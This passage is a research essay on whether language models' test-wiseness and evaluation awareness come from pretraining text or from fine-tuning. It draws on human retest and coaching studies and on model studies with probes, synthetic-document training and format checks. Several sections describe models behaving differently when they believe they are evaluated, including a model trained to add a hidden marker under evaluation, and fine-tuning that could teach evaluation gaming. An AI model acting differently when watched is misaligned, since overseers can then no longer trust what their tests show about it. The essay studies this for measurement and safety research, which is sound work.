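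*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies and found that when people retook tests, their scores stopped improving after the third test. But in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018), people kept getting faster with each repetition, over as many as four tests.

Gains can also be much larger than 0.26. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and found that scores rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation, or 10 IQ points, each time. Memory tasks improved most and creative tasks least. Overall rates of improvement did not vary significantly between people, so those who started with high scores gained about as much as everyone else. If that is generally true, practice has little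 effect on how people rank when they have all taken the test equally often. But it does distort comparisons between first-time and third-time test-takers.

### What coaching adds

Coaching usually combines lessons on the subject, practice questions and advice on taking tests, so it is hard to tell which part works. Researchers have studied coaching most closely for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each section of the SAT is scored from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of about 100 points, so a gain of 10 points is an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations.

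In 1990 Betsy Jane Becker combined 70 estimates of SAT coaching effects from 25 reports. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, reported that the average was 30 points per section and went back to the original reports to see how far to trust that figure. In the studies that assigned students to coaching at random, the median effect was only 12 points in mathematics and 14 on the verbal section. In one of those studies, from 1973, Evans and Pike coached three groups of students in mathematics, and the groups gained 12, 25 and 11 points more than uncoached students.

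Control groups probably explain part of the difference. Wing noted that students who retake the SAT in their last year of school typically gain 20 to 25 points, and a study without a control group may count that gain as an effect of coaching. All of the randomized estimates had a control group, but 30% of the others did not. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) cites much lower results from Becker, of 0.09 for the verbal section and 0.16 for mathematics. Those figures probably leave out studies without a comparison group, which may be why they are lower.

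Longer coaching courses were associated with larger effects in studies without random assignment, but Briggs found little relationship between length and effect in the randomized studies. Students who sign up for a long course may be more motivated, and may have improved more anyway. The randomized courses were also shorter, averaging 16 hours against 36 in the other studies, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of very long courses.

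Becker also used statistical models to try to identify which parts of a course mattered. Practice on test items appeared to add 23.5 points and verbal instruction 16. However, only two of the 70 estimates came from courses without item practice. According to Briggs, the result depended mainly on a single speed-reading course for university students that included neither item practice nor verbal instruction. When he used Becker's models to predict 24 newer estimates, they were typically off by 14 to 29 points, about as much as most of the coaching effects.

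Courses for other tests have often had larger effects. Hao and colleagues list the main earlier reviews before adding their own:

| Review | What people prepared for | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bangert-Drowns, Kulik and Kulik, 1983 | Achievement tests (30 studies) | 0.25 |
| Kulik, Bangert-Drowns and Kulik, 1984 | SAT | 0.15 |
| Kulik, Bangert-Drowns and Kulik, 1984 | Other aptitude and intelligence tests | 0.43 |
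| Hao and colleagues, 2025 | Large educational tests (28 studies) | 0.26 |

In the 1983 review, short courses focused on the test had an effect of 0.17, longer ones with drills had 0.43, and training in broad thinking skills had 0.66, though that last figure came from one study. Hao and colleagues, who had many more studies of broad instruction, found almost the reverse. Courses on general knowledge and skills had an effect of −0.04, courses on the subject of the test had 0.33, and courses that drilled its content and format had 0.32. The number of hours made no significant difference.

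They found that courses that taught test-taking skills, such as guessing, eliminating wrong answers and managing time, had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for courses that did not. The difference was statistically significant, but the courses were not randomly assigned to teach these skills. Courses that teach elimination may also stick more closely to the test in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

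More surprisingly, timed practice tests did not add to the benefit of a course. Courses that included them had an effect of 0.19 and courses without them had an effect of 0.29, a difference that could be due to chance. Hao and colleagues suggest that school and language exams demand more knowledge than tests of cognitive ability do, and that students can rarely practise on the exact questions they will get.

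The effects vary widely between courses. Hao and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.37 around the average of 0.26. If these effects are normally distributed, about a quarter of courses leave scores unchanged or lower them.

### More ability, or only a higher score?

A score can rise after practice because the person has become more able, because something like anxiety or unfamiliar instructions no longer holds the score down, or because they have learned tricks that suit the test.

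Greater ability probably doesn't explain most of the gain from retesting. In a study by Pallentin and colleagues, participants gained about 21 IQ points over three sessions, and few psychologists would say that taking an intelligence test twice makes anyone that much more intelligent. Scharfen and colleagues point out that retesting often changes how well scores predict other things. If everyone had simply become more able, the scores should predict about as well as before.

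Transfer is a more direct test of whether ability has grown. A student who has become better at English should do better on any English test, whereas one who has learned how to take a particular exam should improve mainly on that exam. Hao and colleagues found four studies that checked this. In one, students who had prepared for IELTS, an English exam, took a different English test. Across the four studies, the average effect on the other tests was only 0.06. But the margin of error runs from about −0.10 to 0.22, so these studies cannot rule out that most of the usual gain carries over.

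*Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings* (2005) found that people who passed on their first attempt later did better academically than people who got the same score on their second. Practice may have inflated the second group's scores, but that group had also failed once, which is itself a sign of lower ability, so the difference could have appeared without any inflation. On the knowledge test, second-attempt scores predicted academic performance better than first-attempt scores, perhaps because some people learned more of the subject between attempts.

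Popham (1991), in *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices*, turned the distinction between score and ability into a rule for teachers. Preparation for a test should not raise scores unless it also raises students' mastery of what the test covers. It should also be ethical. He applied these two standards to five common practices:

| Practice | Popham's verdict |
|---|---|
| Special lessons using an old version of the test | Inappropriate: scores rise without mastery |
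| Special lessons using the current version | Inappropriate, and cheating |
| Brief lessons on general test-taking skills | Appropriate |
| Ordinary lessons with practice items only in the test's format | Inappropriate: students are less likely to generalize |
| Ordinary lessons with practice items in several formats | Appropriate |

Many educators disagreed with Popham. He surveyed 172 teachers, administrators and school board members, and most people in every group approved of practising only in the test's format. Depending on the group, 6% to 36% approved of practising on items copied from the current test.

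His approval of lessons in test-taking skills is hard to reconcile with his rule. He argues that the lessons are short and keep unfamiliar items from intimidating students, so that scores reflect what students really know. That argument holds for lessons on dividing up the time or following the instructions. But he also includes calculated guessing, which can raise a score without teaching any of the subject. His rule, applied strictly, would allow the lessons on timing and instructions but forbid those on guessing.

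Training a model on questions from the benchmark that will be used to measure it is equivalent to a person practising on the current test. Training it on large numbers of multiple-choice questions before a multiple-choice benchmark is like practising only in the test's format. Popham's rule also suggests checking what such training has achieved by asking for the same knowledge in a different format. If the gain disappears when the model has to write its own answers, the training mostly taught it to handle multiple-choice questions.

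### What this would predict for a model

The human research suggests three hypotheses about where models get their test-wiseness, but only by analogy. The hypotheses apply more naturally to using cues than to recognizing tests, because the people in these studies knew they were being tested.

If test-wiseness grows with general ability, as its steady rise across school grades might suggest, language models should gain it gradually throughout pretraining. Larger models should have more of it than smaller ones trained on the same text, and no later training stage should stand out. Models should improve more at using some cues than others, since Diamond and Evans found that skill with only some cues rose with intelligence. A very able model would also be better at recognizing staged scenarios, and might notice that a password has turned up too conveniently even if it had read nothing about AI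 testing.

The practice studies suggest instead that exposure to test formats matters most. If so, a model's skill should depend on how much test-like material it has read and be strongest in formats that are common in its training data. It should rise fastest when developers add a lot of this material, for example during mid-training. It might also level off early, because people stop gaining after about three tests and a base model has already seen far more exam questions than any student. The gap between 0.42 and 0.23 in the 1984 meta-analysis is a reason to test models on new items, so that remembered answers aren't mistaken for skill with the format. Skill at recognizing evaluations would depend on exposure to evaluations themselves and to writing about how researchers test AI.

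The third hypothesis is that models learn from direct feedback on their scores, as a student might learn from a coach who marks every attempt. If so, test-wiseness should jump during reinforcement learning and be greatest for whatever the grading program rewards. It may carry over poorly to tests that are graded differently. Nonpartisan Education Review's *The Effect of Testing on Achievement*, which draws on a century of quantitative studies, ranks testing with feedback first among the kinds of testing that raise achievement. However, achievement mostly means learning the subject rather than learning to exploit the test. People can also benefit from practice without feedback. The applicants in Wing's study improved within a few hours, before anyone had told them how they had done on the first version.

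SFT involves both exposure and something like coaching. Its example answers expose the model to more questions and formats, and they also show it how to respond. An improvement during SFT could therefore support either the exposure hypothesis or a broader version of the coaching hypothesis.

Studies of pretraining would have the same problem as the studies of schoolchildren. A model becomes more able during pretraining and also reads more exam papers, so steady improvement across checkpoints would fit both of the first two hypotheses. To separate them, researchers could train two models on equal amounts of text, one with exam questions and one without, and compare their test-wiseness once they are equally good at other tasks.

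## The case that it comes from pretraining text

Without an experiment of that kind, the case for pretraining has to start from the training objective. Next-token prediction rewards a model for using cues to predict the answers when a practice exam is followed by its answer key.

Suppose that the longest of four options is right 40% of the time in such exams, and each of the others 20% of the time. A model that knows nothing about the subject could give each letter a probability of 25%, for an average loss of 1.386 per answer (the natural logarithm of 4). If it gives 40% to the longest option and 20% to each of the others, the loss falls to 1.332. The improvement is only 4%, but it is reliable, and better predictions lower the loss in the same way whether they come from knowing chemistry or from knowing how chemistry teachers write exams. The argument applies to any cue that appears often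 enough in the text.

The same argument applies to recognizing tests. The web contains benchmarks, papers explaining how they work, transcripts of staged scenarios, and discussions about whether models notice them. To predict this writing well, a model has to learn what a staged scenario looks like and which behaviour the testers count as a pass. Researchers often publish their tests of one generation of models before developers train the next, so newer models probably have more of this writing to learn from. That could help explain why the newest model in each company's family did best on EvalDetectBench, although newer models are also more capable.

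Developers also add test-like text on purpose. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists several examples. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo put instruction data (requests paired with good answers) into pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their datasets to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of text for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive trials on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a classifier on those scores to rank the rest. A model may therefore be trained on far more test-like text than a random sample of the web would contain.

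### When Olmo 3 could use each test format

If pretraining teaches models to handle tests, they should be able to do so before any post-training. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through 105 checkpoints and asked it for the same 230 facts in six formats. The facts were simple, such as the capitals of countries and the instruments that musicians play.

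They counted a fact as retrieved when the model gave the first token of the right answer a high enough probability, averaged over ten wordings of the prompt. To allow for guessing, they rescaled each probability p as (p − c)/(1 − c), where c is the chance of guessing right, and required an average above 0.6. This means an average probability above 0.6 before rescaling for an open question, 0.7 with four options and 0.8 with two. They said a format had "emerged" at the first checkpoint where the model could retrieve at least 25% of the facts in that format.

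| Format | Example | Emerged at |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital of Kenya is | 70,000 steps |
| Fill in the blank | The capital of Kenya is ___. | 70,000 steps |
| Open question | What is the capital of Kenya? | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four numbered options | 99,000 steps |
| Negated multiple choice | Which of these two cities is not the capital of Kenya? | 868,000 steps |
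| True or false | The capital of Kenya is Nairobi. | Long-context stage |

(The long-context stage comes after mid-training and before SFT.)

The main phase of pretraining lasted about 1.4 million steps, with 100 checkpoints about 14,000 steps apart. Multiple choice emerged about 7% of the way through, only two checkpoints after completion did. Negated multiple choice emerged about 62% of the way through. The stricter cut-off for questions with two options may explain part of that delay. Even so, for most of pretraining the model could often pick the right option but could rarely pick the wrong one when asked for it. It may have started by only choosing whichever option went best with the subject of the question.

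The order may not be specific to Olmo 3. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks across four model families and found that the models learned them in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and tasks that combined several skills usually came after those skills. None of the tasks was an exam format, but negated multiple choice adds a logical step to ordinary multiple choice, so it fits the pattern that models learn it late.

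Multiple choice adds a step to answering a question, because the model has to find the right answer and then give its label. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolated this step with a task that requires almost no knowledge. The prompt says that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four colours labelled A to D. Every model tested could produce the word "yellow" when asked directly, but some could not reliably produce the right letter. A low score on a multiple-choice test may therefore come from trouble with the question, the format or both. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the same point.

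Wiegreffe and colleagues also replaced the usual letters with unusual ones such as Q, Z, R and X. In some models, including an Olmo 7B model, the earlier layers sometimes still favoured A, B, C or D, and only later layers switched to the letters in the prompt. We would expect this from a model trained on many exams with options labelled A to D. But the Olmo model had also been fine-tuned, so the habit may not come from pretraining.

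### Taking a test and exploiting one

The timeline for Olmo 3 shows when the model could take a multiple-choice test, not when it could exploit one. Elhelo and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from the answers to other questions of the same kind. A question about a capital had four cities as its options, so length and grammar would rarely have given the answer away.

Their results do suggest that elimination was possible. When the model first retrieved a fact through a generation format, such as completion or an open question, it became able to retrieve that fact in other formats on time at rates of 40% to 90%. "On time" means by the first checkpoint where the model had both retrieved the fact in the first format and become competent in the second. When the model first retrieved a fact by choosing between options, the rates were only 3% to 42%. Both ranges exclude true-or-false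 questions as the second format, where the rates were higher.

Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one. If the options for Kenya's capital are Nairobi, Hanoi, Lima and Sofia, a model needs only the continent of each city to answer correctly. The item about "slent" was hard to classify because it involved the same mixture of partial knowledge and technique.

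The format of a question also mattered less as training went on. Early in pretraining, format accounted for 84% of the variation in the log probability Olmo 3 gave to right answers. The share was 60% at the end of the main phase, 36% after mid-training, 12% after the long-context stage and 1% after SFT. The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because Elhelo and colleagues dropped the completion format for models that expect a conversation. Still, much of the decline came late in pretraining, before SFT. This fits the idea that skill with a format rises fastest when developers add a lot of text in that format.

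Elhelo and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so their study doesn't show which text was responsible. Which facts were easy for the model also continued to depend on the format, so it didn't end up with a single store of facts that was equally accessible in every format. This interaction between fact and format grew to account for 23% of the variation in the final model.

### Training on the test task

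If a benchmark's questions and answers leak into the training data, a model can score well by memorizing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied a broader practice they call training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the test to prepare the training data. For example, developers might include many multiple-choice questions because the benchmark is multiple-choice. The model may never see a question from the benchmark. The researchers regard the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

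They tested 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematics problems that take several steps). Since models with more pretraining generally score higher, they fitted an equation that allows for this:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, α is how fast they rise after that, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same amount of pretraining computation. The cutoff is November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention test-like pretraining data around then. The advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

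The researchers then gave every model the same practice before the test. The practice set was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the advantage of the newer models was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the practice, and some that had been guessing improved by more than ten points.

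This result could have other explanations, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create the gap by giving the practice to copies of the older models. The copies gained a slightly larger advantage over the originals than the newer models had, and it disappeared when both groups had further practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of the tests, which is the check that Popham's rule suggests. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. The tester instead measures how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on these benchmarks in their usual format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the benchmarks as multiple-choice questions. When the researchers converted MMLU from multiple choice to the format ARC and HellaSwag normally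 use, the newer models' advantage on it disappeared. Leaked answers would not explain this well, since a model that had memorized them should have some advantage in either format.

These were all base models, so the newer ones seem to have become better at multiple choice before post-training. General ability doesn't explain the difference well either. The Pythia models were trained on text that probably contained few test-like questions, and they did no better than guessing on either benchmark. Qwen 1.5 models, which had instruction data in their pretraining, did much better. After the same practice, both families followed the same trend. This favours exposure to test formats over growing up, among the explanations in the human research.

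A small amount of exposure to exam questions can have a large effect. Before practice, the older models needed about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining to do better than guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as many. The full set of multiple-choice practice questions had 30 million tokens, equal to 0.003% of a pretraining dataset of a trillion tokens. Exam questions could therefore affect test scores even if they were a tiny share of the web, although they might have less effect when scattered among other text than when a model sees them all together just before a test.

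Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, however, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mostly had to infer from scores what the newer models were trained on. Their findings also make it harder to separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT, because instruction data is much the same material that developers use for SFT. When it appears in pretraining, the kind of data may matter more than the stage at which the model is trained on it.

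Later work supports the broader claim that unequal preparation distorts benchmark results. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after training every model on each benchmark's practice questions. Two benchmarks typically agreed about which of two models was better about 76% of the time before this training and 88% of the time after it (average Kendall's τ of 0.52 and 0.76). Base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before the training also tended to score higher on the benchmarks after it. Pretraining therefore seems to set how well a model can do once it is familiar with a test, while familiarity varies from one benchmark to another.

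### Teaching models about evaluation with invented documents

Answering multiple-choice questions well is a very different skill from noticing that an office is staged. To test whether reading about evaluations can change how a model behaves in them, researchers have used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They write large numbers of documents about a fictional world in which models of a certain kind behave in a certain way. They then continue training a model on these documents, much as in pretraining, and check whether it behaves that way itself.

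Tim Hua and colleagues used this method to make a model write Python type hints when it is being evaluated. Type hints are optional labels that specify what kind of data a function expects. In the simplest version, they trained the model for this behaviour only on documents stating that evaluators like code with type hints and ordinary users prefer simpler code. In one test, the model used type hints in about 70% of its answers when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, and in about 12% when told that it was in real use. Before this training, the rate was about 12% in both cases.

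Other versions used documents about a fictional evaluation company, and some then added expert iteration, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on whichever of its own answers show the behaviour they want. Only the simplest version gives clear evidence that documents alone are enough to teach the behaviour. Even in that version, the effect was much weaker when the prompt was worded differently. The prompts also told the model explicitly whether it was being evaluated, so the experiment shows that documents can teach a model what to do in an evaluation, but not that they can teach it to recognize one.

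Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, came closer to testing recognition. They started with 11 statements about a fictional company whose models add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They used GPT-4.1 to expand these into 164,470 documents, about 90 million tokens in total, and trained Qwen3.5-27B on them. Afterwards, the model could use the symbol when it considered a prompt to be a test, but it also reasoned at length about whether to use it.

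They then used SFT and DPO to remove that reasoning. This training also reinforced the symbol itself, because the preferred answers included it on benchmark questions but not in ordinary conversations. The finished model therefore learned from examples as well as documents. The table shows how often the model used the symbol under two conditions: with no extra instructions, and with a prompt saying that it was one of the fictional company's models and was being evaluated.

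| Prompts | No extra instructions | Told of an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.8% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% | 94.3% |
| SG-Bench (safety questions in multiple-choice form) | 0.5% | 66.7% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.7% | 62.1% |

On its own, the model treated knowledge questions as tests but almost never treated safety prompts that way. The SG-Bench result shows that multiple-choice options alone were not enough to trigger the symbol. Yet before this training, Qwen3.5-27B had mentioned in its reasoning in 14% of cases that HarmBench requests might be an evaluation. The documents and examples gave the model a new way to respond to tests, but not a broad ability to identify them.

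Neither experiment shows that ordinary web text has the same effect. The invented documents repeat a few claims consistently across millions of tokens, while real writing about AI evaluation is more varied and rarely describes how a particular model behaves. Both models had also been post-trained to act as assistants before they were trained on the documents. A base model might not apply the documents' claims about an AI model to its own behavior.

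### Why larger models may recognize tests better

Supporters of the pretraining view can also point to model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) report results for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built linear probes from 203 prompts, including some that asked the model directly whether it was being evaluated, and tested the probes on 400 prompts from another dataset. For each model, they used the layer where the probe worked best. The probe's AUROC at that layer moved further from 0.5 as models grew, roughly following a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by a given factor always multiplies the result by the same amount.

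If this held generally, it would fit the idea that evaluation awareness grows with a model's capacity to learn from text. But the Qwen models did not follow the trend, and Chaudhary and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because the models' results were anomalous. They name only ten other models. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so scoring each model by its best layer gives larger ones more chances of a high score by luck. The measure is the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently mislabels tests as real use counts as a success.

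*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports a different pattern in 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. Within a family, probe performance sometimes fell or fluctuated as models grew, so the results did not support a single power law. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, probes worked best at late layers in the smaller models and at early layers in the larger ones.

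Even a perfect power law would not show when models acquire the skill. A model with 70 billion parameters goes through its own pretraining and post-training, separate from those of a model with 8 billion, and could have learned more about tests at any point in either. Chaudhary and colleagues tested only models that had been through instruction tuning, which is SFT on requests and answers, so they cannot separate what pretraining contributed from what came afterwards. To do that, they would need to compare base models of different sizes or follow each model through its checkpoints. There is also evidence that instruction tuning matters more than size.

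### Abilities that a base model doesn't use

The main objection to the pretraining view is that a model may acquire an ability in pretraining but not use it until later. Heidari and colleagues found that the activations of Olmo 3 base models already separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, although fewer than 1% of the models' responses show any sign of awareness. If post-training makes a model use such an ability, it is misleading to say the model's test-wiseness comes from pretraining alone.

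Defenders of the pretraining view can reply that post-training merely brings out what the model learned in pretraining. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions scored 27 percentage points higher on average.

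Wang and Heckel then gave all the models a short course of reinforcement learning. The models trained first on a single problem with its answer supplied, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers. In this second stage, the training rewarded any attempt that matched the model's own most common answer. This supplies very little information about mathematics, but it nearly closed the gap. Models that practised on half of a benchmark did almost as well on the other half, so they had not simply adapted to particular questions.

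Most of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning therefore came from familiarity with the task, which the base model could acquire quickly. However, models that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage after all the models had been given practice on the task, so later training can evidently add abilities as well as bring them out. Qwen models may also be unusually well prepared for benchmarks, since Chaudhary and colleagues note that they have had earlier exposure to some evaluation datasets. But Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern in Llama models.

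The reply can also be taken too far. If every ability that appears after post-training counts as one the base model already had, no result could count against the pretraining explanation. The strength of that explanation depends on how much the later training could have taught. One worked problem and some ungraded practice can't teach a model much mathematics, but 100,000 multiple-choice questions with answers could teach it a lot about how people write such questions, including which cues tend to give the answer away.

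In the equivalent experiment for evaluation awareness, researchers would train a base model just enough to answer questions in conversation, using examples that contain no exam items and never mention testing. They would then ask it to sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. If it did nearly as well as the fully trained model, most of the ability to tell them apart would have come from pretraining.

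## The case that it comes from fine-tuning on example answers

Some of the examples that developers use for SFT mention testing, so they don't meet the conditions of that experiment. On this second view, a model writes "this may be a test" because its developers trained it to copy answers that contain that remark.

People who write model answers by hand probably have little reason to mention that a prompt might be a test. Reasoning models mention it more often, and developers now train on their output. Olmo 3 learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers to one set of safety prompts, and in 21% of them DeepSeek-R1 considered the possibility of a test, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*. Anthropic discloses in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report released with the model) that the supervised data from earlier stages of training included reasoning text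 by previous Anthropic models.

### How copying sets the rate

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text in the example. Suppose that a developer has 500 example answers to risky requests, and that 200 of them remark early on that the request may be a test. Let p be the probability that the model gives to making this remark. Each answer with the remark pushes p up, with a force proportional to 1 − p. Each answer without it pushes p down, with a force proportional to p. (These forces are the gradients of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the remark, log(p/(1 − p)).)

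| p | Push up from 200 answers | Push down from 300 answers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 3 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 160 | 60 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 120 | 120 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 40 | 240 | 1.05 |

The forces balance at 40%, the rate in the examples, where the loss is lowest. A model that starts at 1% will therefore move toward 40% and settle near it if training continues long enough. This can happen even if nobody rewards the remark or intends the model to make it.

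The model also learns what tends to follow a remark about a possible test in the example answers. If a refusal usually follows, the model will learn to refuse after making the remark. Copying the examples could therefore teach evaluation gaming along with verbalized evaluation awareness.

Fine-tuning on example answers that remark on being tested doesn't necessarily teach a model to recognize tests. If the remark appeared at random in 40% of the examples, the model would learn to make it at random, and its remarks would distinguish tests from real use no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). To learn recognition, the model needs examples in which the remark goes with some property of the prompt, such as an implausible coincidence. Using that property then lowers the loss further, just as using the length of the options does on exam questions.

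### How the habit could reach other prompts

A model predicts the remark from features that many prompts share, not from a separate rate stored for each prompt, so training on one kind of prompt changes its behaviour on others.

Suppose the developer's data also contains ordinary questions, and 1% of the answers to them make the remark. In log-odds, that 1% is −4.60, and the 40% for risky requests is −0.41. The model is then given a kind of staged office scene that never appeared in the data. The scene offers an opportunity to do something wrong, though it isn't a risky request, so it activates the relevant feature half as strongly as a risky request does. If the effect on the log-odds is proportional to the feature's strength, the result is halfway between the two values, at −2.50, or a probability of 7.6%. That is nearly eight times the rate for ordinary questions. A real model combines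 many features, but the principle is the same.

Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that a habit can spread much further than this. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to risk harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and one less willing. Both versions then answered ordinary science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train three smaller models, one an older Qwen model and two from other developers.

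The smaller models learned the tendency along with the science. Tang and Yen tested them on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of human harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the cautious version and in 31% after learning from the other version. For Granite-4.1-8B, which is from another model family, the figures were 52% and 28%.

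The two versions of Qwen3-32B would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions in the answers, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training loss, the gap shrank by 59% in Granite and 29% in Qwen2.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink it consistently. Granite and Qwen2.5 therefore learned part of the tendency from word choices that readers would not connect with harm.

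This makes it plausible that a model could learn to suspect tests from examples that never mention them. But Tang and Yen didn't measure evaluation awareness, and the effect was less reliable in other cases. Granite showed little difference when two versions of a Mistral model were the source. Willingness to comply with openly harmful requests didn't consistently follow the source model either.

### Instruction tuning compared with size

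*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran eight experiments on 37 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they asked the models to classify 500 chat transcripts from the collection by Needham and colleagues as evaluations or real use.

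Twenty-four of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people on the same kind of transcript. Models with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance.

Instruction-tuned models scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher than their base models, with the largest gains in Gemma 2 9B (0.17) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.15). Size mattered less, with scores rising by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. On that trend, a base model would have to be about five times larger to match the smallest gain from instruction tuning, and about 270 times larger to match the largest.

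This is weaker support for the fine-tuning view than it first appears, because the models had to answer a question about each transcript, which base models are bad at for reasons unrelated to tests. Nayan and colleagues also trained linear probes, which avoid this problem, and tested them on questions about whether a model was being overseen by its developers. Their results include 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The base model's best probe did better in seven of the pairs, and the average AUROC was 0.72 for both groups. Instruction tuning had improved the models' answers but, by this measure, had not made the difference between tests and real use any clearer in their activations.

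A second problem with crediting SFT is that "instruction tuning" in most released models combines SFT, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with the finished model measures their combined effect, so even a real improvement in recognition could have come from any one of them. Separating them requires a checkpoint after each stage. Heidari and colleagues had these for Olmo 3, and their probes improved after SFT and then changed little. This is more direct evidence for SFT, but it comes from only two models and conflicts with the mixed results for the 11 pairs.

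### What reasoning modes can show

Nayan and colleagues also report that reasoning gives no reliable benefit. Turning on Qwen3's "thinking" mode changed its AUROC by less than 0.015 at every model size, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

Both modes use the same checkpoint, though. The comparison shows the effect of writing out reasoning before answering. It doesn't measure the effect of the training that taught the model to reason, because anything the model learned about tests from copying another model's reasoning would be present in both modes.

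*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compares separate thinking and instruct versions of three models on 240 prompts, half worded like research and half like ordinary requests. The thinking versions always showed more evaluation awareness, with gaps from 9.3% for Qwen3-235B to 30.8% for Qwen3-80B. They noticed signs such as an "unusually structured specification", which the instruct versions explained away as realistic.

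These results may be compatible. Training on reasoning may give a model a habit that persists when the reasoning is switched off, which would explain why the two modes of Qwen3 did equally well. But the two studies also used different prompts and measures. The thinking versions had different training and wrote more before answering, and either difference could have caused the gap.

### Recognizing the format instead of the purpose

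A question with four lettered options looks like part of a benchmark but might come from a student who has pasted in her homework, and a casual message might come from a tester. To find out whether models respond to format or purpose, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts by Viliana Devbunova that combine both formats, benchmark and casual, with both purposes, evaluation and real use. A model therefore can't tell which of these prompts are evaluations from their format alone.

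| Model | AUROC on chat transcripts | AUROC with format and purpose separated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Gemma and Llama correctly labelled more than 90% of the benchmark-style prompts that came from evaluations, but almost none of those that came from real use. They were evidently labelling anything in a benchmark's format as a test. Gemma 3 1B Instruct had the best score on the new prompts, 0.62. It is one of the smallest models in the study, so its score may reflect a quirk in how it responds to the prompts more than any skill.

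Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from instruction tuning. Much of this gain was probably in recognizing formats or answering questions about them, and evaluation awareness usually means more than that. SFT could easily teach these skills because its examples include many questions in standard formats, but the test-like text that developers add to pretraining could teach them too.

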